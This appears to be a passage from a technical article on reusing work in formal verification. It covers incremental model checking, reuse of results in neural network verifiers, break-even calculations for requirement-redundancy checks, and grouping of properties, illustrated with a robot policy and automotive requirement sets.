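Dureja and Rozier's *Incremental design-space model checking via reusable reachable state approximations* presents FuseIC3, a program that reuses work from checking one design when it checks the next. While checking a design, it builds approximate descriptions of the states that the design can reach in one step, two steps and so on. For the next design, it first tries the old proof and the old counterexample. If neither works, it keeps the parts of the old descriptions that are still correct and repairs the rest.

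FuseIC3 had a median speed-up of 1.75 and an average of 5.48 on the same 1,620 air-traffic-control designs, with 34 properties, so a few properties account for much of the gain. It was slower than starting from scratch for six of the properties, because many designs satisfied or violated them trivially and there was little work to save. Checking similar designs one after another raised the median to 2.23, but sorting them took about 30 minutes.

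Reusing results from the C1 run can also help when the policy violates C1 and C2 needs its own run. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (2026) describes a method for verifiers that split a neural network's behaviour into cases according to which neurons are active. When the verifier proves that a combination of active and inactive neurons can't occur in a counterexample, it records the combination. The record stays valid for any later query that refines the first. A search for speeds above 0.8 m/s near a person should count as a refinement of a search for speeds above 0.5 m/s, because any speed above 0.8 is also above 0.5. The method made the Marabou verifier up to 1.9 times as fast on three other tasks, including finding the largest disturbance that a network tolerates.

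### When the redundancy check pays

The redundancy check itself takes time. Let n be the number of constraints, s the average time for one redundancy test, k the number of constraints whose runs the engineer can then skip, and v the time for one verification run. The check saves time if

k · v > n · s

or, equivalently, if a run takes longer than n · s / k.

For the robot, n is 10 and k is 4. If each test takes a tenth of a second, the whole check takes one second and saves time if a verification run takes more than a quarter of a second. Almost any run of a neural network verifier takes longer than that.

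Constraints with deadlines are less favourable, as the sets of car requirements that Henkel and colleagues analysed show. Dividing their analysis time by the number of requirements flagged as redundant gives the shortest run for which the check could pay:

| Set | Requirements | Flagged | Analysis time | Break-even run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dev-f | 146 | 34 | 32.9 min | 1.0 min |
| dev-h | 254 | 11 | 256.8 min | 23 min |
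| dev-10 | 699 | 7 | 819.2 min | 117 min |
| dev-d | 105 | 0 | 28.4 min | never pays |

These thresholds are lower limits because the flagged requirements can't always all be removed. For dev-f, the threshold would be about two minutes if half of the 34 could be removed, and 33 minutes if only one could. For dev-10, it would be 819 minutes, or almost 14 hours, if only one could be removed.

A shorter time limit on each test can lower the threshold. Eight tests on dev-10 ran for the full 15 minutes without an answer. A 5-minute limit would have cut their total time by 80 minutes. The threshold would then have fallen to about 106 minutes, provided the analysis still found all seven redundant requirements.

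Whether a redundancy check saves time also depends on the method. *Analysing Sanity of Requirements for Avionics Systems (Preliminary Version)* found only two formulas in the Honeywell sets that were implied by another. Even if both were in the set whose redundancy check took over two and a half hours, each verification run would have to take more than about 79 minutes for the check to save time overall. But the method lists every reason for each redundancy, and an engineer who only wants to skip runs needs just one.

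It would help to know in advance whether the check is worthwhile. Das, Ugare and colleagues (2026) faced a similar decision in *Uncovering the Limits of Proof Sharing for Neural Networks*, which studies verifiers that pass a whole region of inputs through a network, layer by layer. If the verifier has proved that everything in some region at layer 3 leads to a correct output, it can stop any new query that falls inside that region at layer 3. In a network with seven layers that each take the same time, stopping there saves four sevenths of the query's time. If 60% of queries stop there, the total saving is about 34%, minus the time needed to prepare the stored regions and compare each query with them.

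When too few queries fell inside the stored regions, reuse made verification up to 14% slower. Das and colleagues therefore try 200 queries per image first and turn reuse off if the estimated saving is too small. Their method was on average 1.13 times as fast as always reusing results at fixed layers, but in one case it was still 4% slower than verification without reuse.

An engineer could sample constraints in the same way, testing a random 20 of them against all the others. In dev-f, where 23% of the requirements were redundant, a sample of 20 would contain four or five redundant requirements on average. In dev-10, where 1% were redundant, even a sample of 50 would contain none about 60% of the time. Finding none therefore suggests that the full check will save little, but it doesn't show that the set has no redundancy.

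Saving time is only one reason to run the check. Finding a copied rule that applies to the wrong door is worthwhile even if the check takes longer than the verification it saves.

### Verifying a retrained policy

Engineers usually verify more than one version of a policy. The redundancy tests don't involve the network, so their results remain valid after retraining as long as the constraints, the definitions and any world model the tests used stay the same.

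Over m versions, the engineer pays for the redundancy check once and can skip the implied constraints m times, so the condition becomes

m · k · v > n · s

With 20 versions, the threshold falls from 117 minutes to about 6 minutes for dev-10, and from one minute to about 3 seconds for dev-f. The same effect occurs in D³, with 120 designs instead of versions.

This assumes that every version satisfies the stronger constraints. If only half of them do, and the others need separate runs for everything the engineer had hoped to skip, the threshold for dev-10 is about 12 minutes. Early versions are the most likely to fail, so the engineer can check the weaker constraints first for those. Editing the constraints also adds time, because the engineer has to repeat some redundancy tests.

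Later runs may also become faster for other reasons. *Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2025) lists several verifiers that reuse intermediate results from one network to check a variant produced by further training or fine-tuning. If such a verifier takes 10 minutes for the first version and 2 minutes for each later one, skipping a constraint over 20 versions saves 48 minutes instead of 200. For dev-10, skipping the seven flagged requirements would then save at most 336 minutes, less than the 819 minutes the redundancy check took.

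### Verifiers that check many constraints at once

So far, we have assumed that each constraint is verified in its own run. Some verifiers instead calculate which states the policy can reach, then test every constraint against those states. For these verifiers, v in the break-even condition is only the extra time it takes to test one more constraint.

Suppose the verifier needs three hours to calculate the reachable states and then 10 seconds per constraint. Skipping four of the robot's constraints saves 40 seconds out of more than three hours. For dev-f, skipping all 34 flagged requirements would save less than 6 minutes, so the 33-minute redundancy check would save time overall only from the sixth version onwards.

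Other tools check small groups of similar properties together. *MPBMC* (2026) does this for bounded model checking, which searches runs up to a fixed length. When a solver works on similar properties together, the combinations it rules out for one property can speed up the search for another. Dureja and Rozier measured the effect of grouping on the seven wheel-brake designs, now with about 250 properties each:

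| Method | Total time for seven designs |
|---|---|
| Each property separately | 90.7 min |
| With reuse of earlier results | 84.7 min |
| With reuse and grouping | 34.6 min |

Their program groups properties that depend on nearly the same parts of the design and checks each group as one combined property. If one member fails, the program removes it and checks the rest. Constraints that imply one another often concern the same variables, so grouping constraints and skipping implied ones partly save the same time. An engineer therefore can't multiply the two speed-ups to get the total.

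Combining all the constraints into a single property is usually a bad idea. The verifier then has to track everything any of them mentions, which can take longer than separate runs, and a failure doesn't immediately show which other constraints also fail. Grouping by shared parts may work less well for a neural network than for a brake. Almost every constraint on the robot depends on the whole network, so this method could treat C1 and C9 as similar even though one concerns speed and the other wheelchairs. Grouping constraints by the variables in their formulas, as in the redundancy tests, would separate them.
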